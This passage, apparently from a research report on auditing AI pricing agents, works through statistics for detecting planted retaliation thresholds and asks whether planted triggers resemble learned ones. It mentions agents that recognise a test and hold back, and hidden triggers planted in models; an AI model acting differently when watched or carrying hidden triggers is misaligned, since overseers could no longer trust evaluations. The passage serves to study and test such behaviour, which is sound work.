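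If the second team finds 18 of 20 planted thresholds, its detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 68 to 99 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end of that interval, the team would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding 18 or more. If it were at the upper end, the team would have the same chance of finding 18 or fewer. Finding 90 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 82 to 95 per cent.

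Suppose the team also wrongly flags one of 20 agents that have no threshold, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. An evaluator who starts with odds of one to nine that the pricing agent has a threshold can now update on a clean result:

(1/9) × (0.10/0.95) ≈ 0.012.

If an agent passes a test with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false positive rate, the probability that it has a threshold falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If the true detection rate is 68 per cent, the probability falls only to about 3.6 per cent. If the test flags the agent, the odds at the 90 per cent detection rate become (1/9) × (0.90/0.05) = 2, or two to one in favour of a threshold. That is too uncertain for a final report, so the evaluator should replay the trigger on fresh copies of the agent.

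The overall detection rate can hide a weakness. These invented results also add up to 18 out of 20:

| Planted trigger | Found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One large cut | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| A running total of small cuts | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Repeated cuts by a new rival while sales are high | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |

An evaluator worried about the last kind of trigger learns almost nothing about it from the overall figure of 90 per cent. The team should report results for each kind separately and plant more triggers of the kinds that matter most.

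If the planted agents retaliate whether or not they are in a test, the detection rate does not measure how well the evaluation catches agents that recognise a test and hold back. The comparison of behaviour with and without test cues therefore needs its own check. A model like Hua and colleagues' is suitable for this because its behaviour is harmless and its response to test cues is already known. If the comparison finds no difference in that model, then finding none in the pricing agent is little evidence that the agent behaves the same outside tests.

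### Whether planted thresholds resemble learned ones

A detection rate measured on planted thresholds applies to a real agent only if the agent's threshold is about as hard to find as the planted ones. Hand-coded rules, such as those of the punishers in the pricing audit, have an exact trigger and a consistent response. Thresholds learned in training are less regular. In Tran and Yu's agents, for example, the triggers depended on the round number or the starting price.

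Training a rule into a model is a more realistic way to plant it, but the rule may still be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model, whereas behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The gap between 51.3 and 22.2 per cent in their results shows how much the training method matters, even among planted behaviours. Evaluators should therefore plant thresholds in several ways and give most weight to the lowest detection rate.

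Evaluators could also test their procedure on thresholds that nobody planted. A team could train many small pricing agents in markets where rivals often make small accidental price cuts, then read each finished policy in full to find any thresholds that had emerged. A second team that hadn't seen the policies would look for the thresholds using only a limited number of rounds of play against the agents. The first team would know the answers exactly, as with planted rules. A small agent's threshold may be easier to find than a language model's, so a high detection rate would be encouraging but not conclusive. A low rate would be a clear warning about the procedure.
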